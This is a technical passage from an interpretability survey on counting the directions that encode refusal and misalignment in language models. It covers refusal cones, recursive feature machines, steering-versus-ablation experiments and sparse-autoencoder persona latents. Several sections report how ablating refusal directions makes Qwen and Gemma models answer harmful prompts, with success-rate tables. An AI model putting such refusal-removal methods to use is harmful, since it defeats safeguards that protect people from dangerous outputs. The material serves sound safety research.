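At each training step, the search draws random directions from the cone and scores both them and the b's on the two requirements. It then adjusts the b's and makes them perpendicular again. The researcher sets N in advance, trains cones of increasing size, and checks how well the directions inside them work.

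Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. A five-dimensional cone therefore means that there is a region of directions that can each suppress refusal when ablated alone, not that five directions must be removed.

The limit of five is also approximate. As the cone's dimension grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and this happened at lower dimensions in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. In Gemma 2 2B the weakest directions got much worse at five dimensions, and Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this model doesn't support a cone of that size. Without a minimum score for the weakest direction, choosing between four and five is a judgment call.

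A single underlying direction could produce a cone with several dimensions if refusal depended only on the direction through the middle of the cone, and if a partial reduction along that direction were enough to stop a refusal. Ablating one of the b's removes 1/N of an activation's component along the middle direction, which is half in two dimensions and a fifth in five. The b's would therefore fail first as N grew, because they are the furthest from the middle, and Wollschläger and colleagues did find that the b's tend to degrade first.

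One of their experiments suggests the opposite. They sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one for each prompt. For comparison, they sampled the same number of random outputs while ablating a single optimized direction. The varied directions did better when there were few samples, which suggests that different directions work on somewhat different prompts, but this advantage disappeared with many samples.

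### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

The b's are perpendicular, so ablating one leaves an activation's components along the others unchanged, but only at the layer where the ablation happens. Later layers take the altered activation as input, so their outputs may differ.

Suppose the next layer adds an activation's first coordinate to its second, so (3, 1) becomes (3, 4). If an experimenter ablates the first coordinate before that layer, the layer receives (0, 1) and outputs (0, 1). The second coordinate ends at 1 instead of 4, although the two axes are perpendicular.

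Wollschläger and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They optimized a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, and found that ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. Intervening on either of two perpendicular directions may therefore interrupt the same process.

They propose a stricter test called representational independence, which two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Their search penalizes changes in these cosines over the first 90% of layers, so the directions it finds meet the condition approximately.

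The search found several such directions, each nearly independent of the difference of means and of the others. Each new direction suppressed refusal less well than the one before. Wollschläger and colleagues leave open whether this is because the model has few independent mechanisms or because the growing list of constraints makes the search harder.

They also ablated these directions together in Gemma 2 2B. Refusal fell further with each added direction, which is better evidence that the directions contribute separately than the cone itself is. But it took four independent directions to suppress refusal more than the single difference-of-means direction did. A researcher could therefore count one direction or about four for the same amount of suppression, depending on which directions they start with.

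### The recursive feature machine

The recursive feature machine can return several directions from a single label, and it needs no gradient search through the language model. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. It predicts a label for a new activation by comparing it with labeled examples, and it gradually learns which directions matter for the comparison:

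1. Choose a matrix M that sets how much each direction counts toward the distance between two activations.
2. Fit a predictor f that gives nearby examples more influence than distant ones.
3. At each example, compute the gradient ∇f, the direction in which a small change in the activation raises the prediction fastest.
4. Average the matrices ∇f∇fᵀ over all the examples, use the result as the new M, and repeat from step 2.

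The matrix in step 4 is the average gradient outer product. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the prediction varies along its eigenvector.

For a linear predictor, the gradient is the same weight vector everywhere, so the matrix has only one direction with a nonzero eigenvalue. Nonlinear predictors can have more. Take the earlier example in which the label is the sign of S·N, for two independent normal variables. If the predictor learns f = S·N, its gradient is (N, S), and the average matrix is

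[[1, 0], [0, 1]].

Both eigenvalues are 1, so the count is two. The difference of means and the least-squares probe both found no directions here. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) recommends the method when the label depends on more than one direction or depends on them nonlinearly.

A correct count doesn't guarantee the right directions to ablate. In the earlier example with features (S + N, N) and a label that depends only on S, the best predictor has the gradient (1, −1) everywhere, so the count of one is correct. But this is also the probe's direction, and ablating it leaves S readable.

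*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) adapts the method to refusal and keeps up to five eigenvectors. If the starting matrix M contained only a probe direction, the method would always find exactly one direction, because the gradients stay within the directions M already contains. Winninger therefore adds the ten directions along which the activations vary most.

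By the same argument, this version can return at most 11 directions, all in the space spanned by the probe and those ten. This restriction could matter because high-variance directions had unusually little effect on model outputs in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*. Winninger hoped to determine the number of directions automatically from the eigenvalues, but reports that their relation to actual performance is unclear.

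### Comparing four methods on five Qwen models

Winninger also ran the most direct comparison of these methods, using four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that reason at length before answering, and Qwen2.5 7B, which answers directly. It compared four methods: difference of means, refusal cones, the feature machine, and a clustering method that computes a difference of means for each topic and keeps the least similar ones. Two language models judged the answers and agreed 84% of the time.

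The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model answered with harmful information after the removal of one, three or five directions.

| Model | Unmodified | Difference of means (1) | Cones (1 / 3 / 5) | Topic clusters (1 / 3 / 5) | Feature machine (1 / 3 / 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.75 / 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.72 / 0.94 |
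| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.45 / 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.83 / 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.23 / 0.28 / 0.34 | 0.02 / 0.22 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.62 / 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.00 | 0.06 | not run | 0.00 / 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.17 / 0.19 |

On Qwen3 8B, one direction from the feature machine scored about the same as one from a cone (0.20 and 0.23). With five directions, the feature machine reached 0.73 and the cone 0.34. Winninger sets the threshold at a rate of 0.50 and concludes that this model needs at least three directions. With cones or clusters, the same threshold gives a count above five.

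The slow rise for cones comes partly from how they are trained. The search rewards each direction only for how well it works on its own, so the extra directions may largely repeat what the first one does.

The feature machine's rate increased with the number of directions except between one and three directions on two models, where it went from 0.77 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.73 to 0.72 on Qwen3 1.7B. Winninger writes that the increase is monotonic. Both drops are within the reported error, so the rate was effectively flat over that range. In both models, most of the later gain came between three and five directions. Cones and clusters also stalled between three and five directions on Qwen2.5 7B, as did cones on Qwen3 4B and clusters on Qwen3 1.7B.

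Removing any direction might weaken refusal just by disturbing the model, so Winninger also removed random ones. Refusal did not change in Qwen3 8B and 14B, even with ten random directions removed. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.22 to 0.45, so general disturbance could explain much of the effect in the smallest model.

Even for the larger models, the control is easy to beat. A random direction in a space with thousands of coordinates carries very little of any activation, so removing ten such directions barely changes anything. The feature machine searches the 11-dimensional space in which activations vary most, so random directions drawn from that space would be a better control.

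The choice of layers may also favor the feature machine. Winninger chose them by how accurately the kernel predictor classified held-out prompts. If the other methods had to use layers chosen for the kernel, they were at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage is hard to judge, because accurate classification at a layer doesn't guarantee that removing directions there will suppress refusal. Arditi and colleagues selected directions by their effect on the model's behavior, which is closer to what the comparison measures, and the feature machine might have done even better under that rule.

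The training conditions also differed. Winninger developed the starting matrix on Qwen3 8B, the model where the feature machine has its largest lead over cones. The feature machine was trained on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in four languages, while the cones were trained on two standard prompt collections. The multilingual set drew partly on HarmBench, which also supplied the test prompts, so some test prompts may have influenced the directions.

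Winninger trained the Qwen3 cones with the models' reasoning switched off, though the tests involved long reasoning. This mismatch can't explain the whole gap, because cones also did worse on Qwen2.5 7B, which doesn't reason at length. Winninger also removed the feature machine's later directions only partially, so the removals weren't equal.

Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. The Qwen3 results fit this, but size can't be the only cause. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a single difference-of-means direction in Qwen2.5 14B and measured an attack success rate of 76%, compared with 6% for Qwen3 14B here. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but they got similar results with this method on Qwen2.5 7B, 69% and 65%. The difference at 14B is therefore probably due more to how Qwen3 was trained, or how it reasons before answering, than to its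 number of parameters.

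## How comparing, steering and removing directions give different counts

Researchers who agree on a set of directions can still disagree on the count, because they can test the directions in several ways. They can measure the angles between them, check whether a classifier can use them to predict the label, add them to the model's activations while it generates text, or remove them from those activations.

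A label is readable at a layer if a classifier can predict it from the activations there. A direction is sufficient for a behavior if adding it produces the behavior, and necessary if removing it stops the behavior. When two directions are each sufficient for a behavior, removing one may not stop it, because the other can still produce it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise argues that changing a model's output through one set of components doesn't show that those components are necessary.

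The results of steering and removal also depend on the test conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that another feature may compensate for a removed one on different inputs, and that an added direction may bypass the computation that normally produces it.

### Eleven refusal directions compared by angle

Joad and colleagues ran most of these tests on the same 11 refusal directions. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and assistance with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

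Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of at least 0.95. Topic is a more plausible explanation, so the researchers rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the directions. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewritings changed the number of responses in the intended style by no more than 7, so the evidence that topic and refusal type are separable comes mostly from one case.

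Even comparing angles gives more than one count. Joad and colleagues found two clusters, one with seven content-policy categories and one with four categories of requests that the model can't properly answer. Based on their published cosines, a matrix with the 11 unit directions as its rows has a stable rank of about 1.6, but it takes at least four perpendicular directions to account for 90% of the rows' total squared length.

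The directions also have a lot in common. The average cosine between them is 0.55, and each has a cosine between 0.57 and 0.96 with the average of all 11. Some of this overlap may come from the method, since ten of the directions were computed by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts.

### What equal refusal rates show

At a steering strength of α = 100, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control. But refusal rates this high can't distinguish a shared mechanism from unrelated ones, because any mechanism that makes the model refuse everything scores 100% on both measures.

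The direction for incomplete requests made Qwen-7B refuse only about half of all prompts, and Llama-3-8B about two thirds, at strengths where every other direction made them refuse at least 85%.

Differences also appear in Gemma at lower strengths. The table compares the 11 directions, ordered by their cosine with the direction for assistance with crimes. The last column gives the share of refused prompts that the model stopped refusing when that direction was ablated. The test set mixes all the categories.

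| Refusal direction | Cosine with crime direction | Harmless prompts refused at α = 60 | Main reason given in steered refusals | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance with crimes | 1.00 | 100% | Safety | 14.1% |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 100% | Safety | 0.4% |
| Safety concerns | 0.89 | 96% | Safety | 0.4% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.81 | 99% | Safety | 1.3% |
| Unqualified advice | 0.80 | 100% | Safety | 0.0% |
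| General safety | 0.73 | 99% | Safety | 1.8% |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding | 0.72 | 96% | Safety | 4.0% |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.57 | 71% | Capability | 1.3% |
| Unsupported tasks | 0.48 | 69% | Capability | 3.1% |
| Treating the model as human | 0.41 | 66% | Capability | 0.4% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 47% | Unclear request | 0.0% |

A fairer test of the shared-control idea is to compare directions at strengths that cause similar over-refusal. The crime direction at α = 30 made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for treating the model as human made it refuse 100% and 66%, respectively, at α = 60. The trade-off was similar, although the second direction needed twice the strength. However, a difference would have been hard to detect because all 11 directions already produced at least 89% refusal of harmful prompts at α = 10, the lowest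 strength in the sweep.

The cosines may explain why some directions need more strength. If only the component along the crime direction mattered, steering with α = 60 along the unsupported-task direction would have the same effect as α ≈ 29 (0.48 × 60) along the crime direction. Interpolating between the published strengths then predicts 63% over-refusal, and the actual figure was 69%. For incomplete requests, the prediction is 53% and the actual figure was 47%.

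In Gemma, the over-refusal rates are better evidence for one main control over whether the model refuses than the saturated results alone. The exception is the unqualified-advice direction, which caused 82% over-refusal at α = 30, more than the crime direction did. So if the directions share an axis, the crime direction is not exactly that axis.

### One control for refusing, several for the wording

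Gemma's stated reasons for refusing differed by direction. Under the capability directions, it refused harmful requests by citing its own limitations in at least 92% of cases, while under the content-policy directions it mostly cited safety. Counting directions by their effect on wording would therefore give about three in Gemma. The result is less clear in Llama, where steering along the treating-as-human direction most often produced safety refusals.

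In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) measured changes in the wording of refusals while keeping the decision to refuse nearly fixed. They gave Gemma-2-9B questions it already declined to answer, such as "What is your system prompt?", and added the difference of means between harmful and neutral prompts. Phrases about harm and safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions of the same size. The model still refused more than 80% of the time.

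The reverse experiment used harmful prompts and added a direction extracted from questions about the model itself. Phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. This increase of 2.5 is about a third of the 7.8 increase in the first experiment, though Khindkar and Povarova describe the effect as about ten times weaker. The two experiments used different phrase lists and only ten prompts per condition.

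These experiments weaken the argument that directions with equal refusal rates must work through the same mechanism. Scoring refusal as yes or no ignores how the model words its refusals, which is where the directions differ most.

### What remains after ablation

In Gemma, adding any one of the 11 directions was enough to induce refusal, but none was necessary for it. Adding the hate-speech direction made the model refuse everything, yet removing it ended only 0.4% of refusals.

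Ablating the safety-derived direction from the earlier example had a much larger effect. Gemma refused every harmful prompt in this test before ablation. Afterward, it refused 0–15% of the content-policy prompts and 34–45% of the prompts in the other four categories, so ablation also removed more than half of the non-safety refusals.

The corresponding rates were 11–49% for Llama and 15–47% for Qwen. These are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the test prompts based on what Gemma refused, and Llama and Qwen may not have refused some of them in the first place.

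The safety-derived direction can't be the general-safety direction in the table, which removed only 1.8% of refusals. In the same study, a direction from another 32 harmful prompts in the same safety dataset removed 76%. The choice of prompts for a category can therefore change whether its direction looks necessary.

A single direction built from several categories did better than most of the category directions. Joad and colleagues report that a direction sampled evenly across all 11 categories removed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma, but their detailed results show that these figures come from other directions. The Qwen figure is for a direction from the safety dataset alone. The Llama and Gemma figures are the best of five samples under a different selection rule, which averaged 65.5% and 78.9%. Evenly sampled directions averaged 35.0% in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama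 and 45.8% in Gemma.

One well-chosen direction can remove most refusals in all three models, but the overall percentages mostly reflect content-policy refusals, which made up most of the test prompts. The best direction for Gemma removed 97% of these but only 41% of non-safety refusals.

### How all of these results can hold

Partial overlap between directions affects steering and ablation differently. Suppose there are 11 unit directions, each the sum of a component along a shared axis u and a component of its own. The individual components are perpendicular to each other and to u, and every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5. Each direction then has a cosine of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with u.

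- The directions are 60° apart, so a comparison of angles suggests 11 directions.
- Steering with strength α adds 0.71α along u. Any of the 11 can trigger refusal if the experimenter makes α large enough, which suggests one.
- Ablating one direction removes 0.71² = 50% of a signal along u. Ablation has no strength to turn up, so half the signal remains.
- Averaging all 11 mostly cancels their separate parts. The squared cosine between the average and u is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/11) ≈ 0.92, so ablating the average leaves only 8% of the signal.

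If the model keeps refusing until most of the shared signal is gone, ablating one direction will reduce refusal only a little, while ablating the average direction will reduce it a lot. The parts that the directions don't share largely survive both ablations, and they could sustain some kinds of refusal and determine how refusals are worded.

This arithmetic shows that the results are compatible, but not that Gemma works this way. It doesn't explain why ablating the hate-speech direction had almost no effect even on content-policy refusals, whose directions mostly lie close to it. Two separate mechanisms that each trigger refusal could also produce equal rates under strong steering.

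### Requiring steering and ablation to agree

A researcher could report a count only if both adding and removing directions support it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the number of directions at which both adding them and removing them stop improving control. The paper counts an output as a success only if it is also coherent.

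Tests in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B used one, two, three and five directions. For ordinary safety refusals, one direction was enough for both steering and removal. Directions from three extraction methods worked in Qwen and directions from two worked in Llama, so needing only one direction doesn't mean that direction is unique.

The safety directions did little to reduce refusals when the prompt told the model to refuse every request, even though one direction had worked when the prompt told it to refuse only harmful requests. In Llama, the benefit of adding directions from one extraction method leveled off after three, but removing as many as five had little effect. In Qwen, removing directions changed the refusals but also made the text less coherent.

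Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general contexts has a richer geometry, but they also changed the extraction method, computing the safety directions from prompts and the general directions from completed responses. In addition, an instruction to refuse stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it at every new token. The five directions may therefore have failed because they were the wrong ones, rather than because the behavior needs more than five.

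### Readable directions that control little

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tested whether a direction that detects a behavior also controls it. Gemma 2 2B answered questions about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUC 1.000), but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

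The difference of means also separated the questions perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The study then built two directions from the model's output vocabulary, one from cautious opening words and one from words of refusal. Their cosine similarity was only 0.12. The refusal-word direction, the study's control, separated real from invented things with an AUC of only about 0.7.

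The evidence is mixed on whether directions that detect a behavior also control it. Adding the cautious-word direction reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40%. In a smaller test with 20 invented things, adding this direction raised refusals from 60% to 85%, while the part of the refusal-word direction perpendicular to it raised them to 80%. The detector steered about as well as the supposed control. The clearest failure is the difference of means, which detected perfectly but pushed the model the wrong way.

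A low cosine between two directions also doesn't show whether a behavior can be steered. The same study found one vocabulary direction that both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped JSON, a data format, in code markers. The difference-of-means direction for this behavior was nearly perpendicular to the vocabulary direction.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it used directions of equal length at the same layer of Llama-3.1-70B to make the model use tools less. The model averaged 1.235 tool uses when steered with a probe that had an AUC of 1.000, 0.235 with the difference of means, and 1.755 with a probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe direction had some effect, but much less than one might expect from its perfect AUC.

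The probe's weights may have been canceling noise, as in the earlier two-variable example. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, probe directions for values such as those expressed in a text had average absolute cosines of only 0.025–0.037 with the mean-difference directions that steered those values. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found across 50 behaviors that larger gaps between the examples don't predict better control either.

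Activations can affect a model's output even when probes perform poorly on them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision models that count objects. Probes recovered little information about the count from some middle-layer activations, but replacing those activations changed the models' answers.

### When removal appears to do nothing

Models depend on some readable directions more than others. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth probe's direction changed behavior on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for random features. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that nesting depth was readable from the residual stream of small models trained on bracket sequences, but that removing its direction didn't reduce accuracy on the harder tests. However, interventions inside the attention mechanism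 suggested that the models did use depth.

Necessity scores also depend on the scale used. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found eight-dimensional subspaces for three kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The subspaces scored 0.86, 0.98 and 0.40 for sufficiency but below 0.07 for necessity. On the necessity scale, 0 is the effect of removing random directions and 1 is the effect of setting the entire layer to zero. Zeroing a layer disrupts much more than sycophancy, so a subspace could contribute substantially to the behavior and still score close to 0.

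A removal can also fail to erase the information it targets. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) removed two, four or eight directions at layer 24 of a model, and a classifier could still read the label with a score of 0.91–1.00. If the model's answers stay the same after such an edit, a researcher can't conclude that the model doesn't use the label, because the label is still available to it.

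## What sparse autoencoders count

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from a large sample of a model's activations, without labels. Researchers then look for the learned units, called latents, that respond to a behavior such as refusal or misalignment. They may find tens, hundreds or thousands of latents for a behavior that one dense direction can switch on, mostly because the number of latents is not the number of dimensions.

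### How an SAE rewrites an activation

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z, one per latent, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from that list:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. A latent fires when its z is above zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but limits how many latents may fire. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-4o SAE with 2.1 million latents, of which at most 64 fire on any token.

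Decoder directions are vectors in the residual stream, so experimenters can add or ablate them like any other direction. A widely used SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 latents, but the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, so at most 4,096 of the decoder directions can be linearly independent.

Take a residual stream with two coordinates and an SAE with three latents:

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (0, 1),  d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

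Since d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, the three latents span two dimensions. The matrix whose rows are these directions has squared singular values of 2 and 1, so its stable rank is 1.5.

The sparsity limit explains why training might produce the third latent. Suppose the activation (3, 4) is common and only one latent may fire. Without d₃, the best reconstruction is 4d₂ = (0, 4), which has an error of 3. With d₃, the reconstruction 5d₃ is exact. If two latents could fire, 3d₁ + 4d₂ would also be exact, so d₃ would not improve the reconstruction.

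Setting a latent to zero also differs from ablating its direction. The SAE encodes the activation (3, 0) as 3d₁, so latent 3 is already zero and setting it to zero changes nothing. Ablating d₃ changes the same activation to (1.92, −1.44).

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries tend to produce more latents per concept, even when the language model stays the same. This is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) describes an earlier case involving base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A small SAE had one base64 latent, and a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

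Absorption can leave gaps in what a general latent fires on. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent that at first fires on all numerical quantities, but may stop firing on dates and percentages once the SAE has separate latents for them. A general refusal latent could develop similar gaps if the SAE also learned latents for particular kinds of harmful request. It would then score lower in any ranking based on how often latents fire, even though it still covered most refusals.

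To test whether latents are made of smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It expressed latents from a large SAE as sparse combinations of "meta-latents", which resembled the latents of smaller SAEs. Some latents in the larger SAE apparently combined several latents from smaller SAEs, like d₃ in the example. Increasing the dictionary size therefore doesn't simply reveal finer pieces, and no size is the obvious one to use for counting.

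### Refusal latents, from seven to several hundred

Joad and colleagues looked for refusal latents at the token just before the reply. They scored each latent by how often it fired on harmful prompts that the model refused, minus how often it fired on benign prompts that the model answered. A latent that fires on 80% of the first group and 10% of the second scores 0.7. A latent that fires on every prompt scores zero, even if it fires ten times as strongly on the refused ones.

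The experiment averaged the decoder directions of the top latents into one vector and steered with it, using between 1 and 15 latents. Performance was best near 10, with smaller sets unstable and larger ones adding noise. Ten is therefore the number of latents worth averaging to get one good direction, and doesn't show that the behavior has ten dimensions. Steering with the averaged vector had much the same effect as steering with the dense directions.

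The latents also reproduce the dense directions fairly well. For each prompt, Joad and colleagues added up the decoder directions of the top refusal latents, weighted by how strongly each fired, and compared the sum with the difference of means for the prompt's category. The average cosine was between 0.85 and 0.97 for all 11 categories. The dense direction accounts for about 72% of the sum's squared length at a cosine of 0.85 and about 94% at 0.97.

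They take this as evidence that the 11 directions draw on largely shared latents. If so, the weights on those latents must vary a lot by category. The dense directions for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous are nearly perpendicular, and the sums match the dense directions closely enough that the sums for these two categories must typically be at least 48° apart. The same latents therefore can't be contributing to both sums in the same proportions.

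To measure the sharing, the researchers kept the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each of 11 categories in Gemma. They report that all 11 lists shared 878 latents at layer 9, 893 at layer 20 and 882 at layer 31. They call these a shared core and describe a tail of latents specific to a few categories. These totals can't be right as published, because the researchers also report pairs of lists that share only 787, 767 and 731 latents at those layers, and a set common to all 11 lists can't be larger than the overlap between any two.

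More worryingly, the overlaps don't increase with the similarity of the directions. At layer 20, the categories for unqualified advice and for treating the model as human share 952 latents, though the cosine between their directions is 0.47. Hate speech and safety concerns share only 771, with a cosine of 0.88. Tied scores may explain this. At a single token, most latents probably never fire in either group, so they all score zero. If fewer than 1,000 latents score above zero, a sorting routine could fill the rest of every list with the same zero-scoring latents.

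The shared core looks much smaller in the top-10 lists, where Joad and colleagues report seven latents that recur across settings and 13 that are specific to one setting. Some of the 13 concern requests to transcribe audio, for instance, and others concern harassment. This version of the core and tail is easier to believe, since latents near the top of the ranking do separate the two groups.

Even these latents are hard to name consistently. A language model labeled each one from the prompts that activated it most. Latent 7137 was labeled "Malware and doxxing requests" on crime prompts, but on prompts beyond the model's abilities it was labeled as a latent for translating or transcribing attached media.

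### OpenAI's ten persona latents

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment in two steps, which they call model diffing. First, they ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad data, and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system message. Using nine misaligned models, they ranked the latents by how much this average had risen and kept the top 1,000.

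In the second step, the researchers tested those latents by steering. They added each decoder direction to the original GPT-4o at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then tried 15 strengths for each of these and used the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, which produced a final set of ten. Steering with a negative strength also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

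The strongest latent, ranked 10th, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. The team calls it the toxic persona latent. Of the other nine, six relate directly or loosely to sarcasm and three to fiction or first-person narrative. A researcher could reasonably report ten latents or group them into three themes.

The cutoff has a large effect here because some of the final ten ranked low in the first step. Wang and colleagues also repeated the ranking with prompts from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 evaluation prompts. The table shows how many of the final ten each cutoff would have kept.

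| Latents kept after ranking | Ranked on evaluation prompts | Ranked on fine-tuning prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 300 | 7 | 4 |
| 600 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 |

The middle column has to reach ten because the team chose the ten latents from that ranking. Nobody steered with the roughly 2.1 million latents below the cutoff, so it is unknown how many latents in total can induce misalignment.

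The ten decoder directions also overlap. They are more similar to each other than the directions of random latents are, and the four most similar all concern sarcasm. None are duplicates, so strictly speaking they probably span ten dimensions, but some of those dimensions may contribute little.

### Ranking by attribution

A latent can become much more active after fine-tuning without causing any misalignment. To address this, a later study by two members of the same team, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), ranks latents by their estimated effect on the model's answer. This method requires only the misaligned model.

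They sampled 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, each pair from the same prompt. For each answer they computed the attribution of latent i at every prompt token:

δᵢ = −(g·dᵢ)((a − ā)·dᵢ)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. The result estimates how much the loss would rise if the component along dᵢ were reset to its average value. The researchers averaged this estimate over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the average for the aligned answer from the average for the misaligned one, and ranked latents by the difference.

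Suppose one latent's component is 10 above average but doesn't affect the answer, while another's is 4 above average and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.1. Their attributions are 0 and 0.4. Ranking by attribution therefore puts the second latent higher, whereas ranking by activation would probably put the first higher.

In the steering test, more of the top 100 latents by attribution could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than of the top 100 by activation change, and the average effect was larger. The two methods therefore select different sets, although Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report how many latents the lists share. The strongest latent for steering toward misalignment, which they call "provocative", responds to emotionally charged political argument. It also came first by attribution in a second experiment, on a model that too readily validated users' beliefs.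 They don't say how the provocative latent relates to the toxic persona latent.

Attribution doesn't produce a dimension either. For simplicity, the formula ignores the encoder and uses only the activation's component along dᵢ, so a latent can score highly without firing. In the example with three latents, take the activation (3, 4), an average of zero, and a loss that falls by 0.1 for each unit along d₃. Only latent 3 fires, but the attributions for latents 1, 2 and 3 are 0.18, 0.32 and 0.50. Latents with overlapping decoder directions therefore all receive attribution, which makes the list of important latents longer.

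Attribution can also miss latents. It is a first-order estimate, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that it is poor where the gradient is close to zero. If either of two latents is enough to make a misaligned answer nearly certain, a small change in one may barely affect the loss, and both could get low scores.

### The search in open-weight models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, ran a similar search in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning both on bad medical advice. They subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's at the last token of the prompt template, just before the reply. Then they ranked all 131,072 latents by the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and this difference, and kept the top 200.

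They tested these latents at several layers by steering the models on 32 two-choice questions. The latents with the largest effects were mostly around layers 7–11 in Llama and 11–15 in Qwen, so they chose layers 11 and 15. From the 200 latents at each of those layers, they picked ten by hand. As with GPT-4o, the selection includes latents for jailbreak personas, villains and sarcasm.

The ten Llama latents have cosines of 0.08 to 0.13 with the activation difference. If their decoder directions were perpendicular, they would together account for about 11% of the difference's squared length, and the Qwen latents would account for about 9% under the same assumption. Most of what fine-tuning changed at that token lies outside the latents that the researchers judged relevant, though much of the rest may be unrelated to misalignment.

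The top 200 latents were fairly stable when Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. All three lists shared 145 in Llama and 158 in Qwen. The ten selected Llama latents appeared in every list, but only five of the ten Qwen latents did. Much of the instability seems to come from the cutoff, because 93–100% of one seed's top 100 appeared in another seed's top 200.

The SAE's training data may matter more. In a preliminary comparison in Llama, an SAE trained only on ordinary pre-training text yielded substantially fewer misalignment latents than SAEs whose training data included chats. OpenAI's SAE was also trained only on pre-training text and still yielded ten strong latents, but it was 16 times as large and trained on far more data.

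*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) extended the search to four models. Fine-tuning changed the average activation of at least 7% of latents, or more than 9,000 in the smallest SAE. For each type of training data, the researchers looked through the 200 latents whose average activation increased most and chose candidates whose descriptions seemed relevant. They then steered with each candidate, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers.

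| Model | Candidates | Latents that induced misalignment | Highest misalignment rate, one latent | Highest misalignment rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
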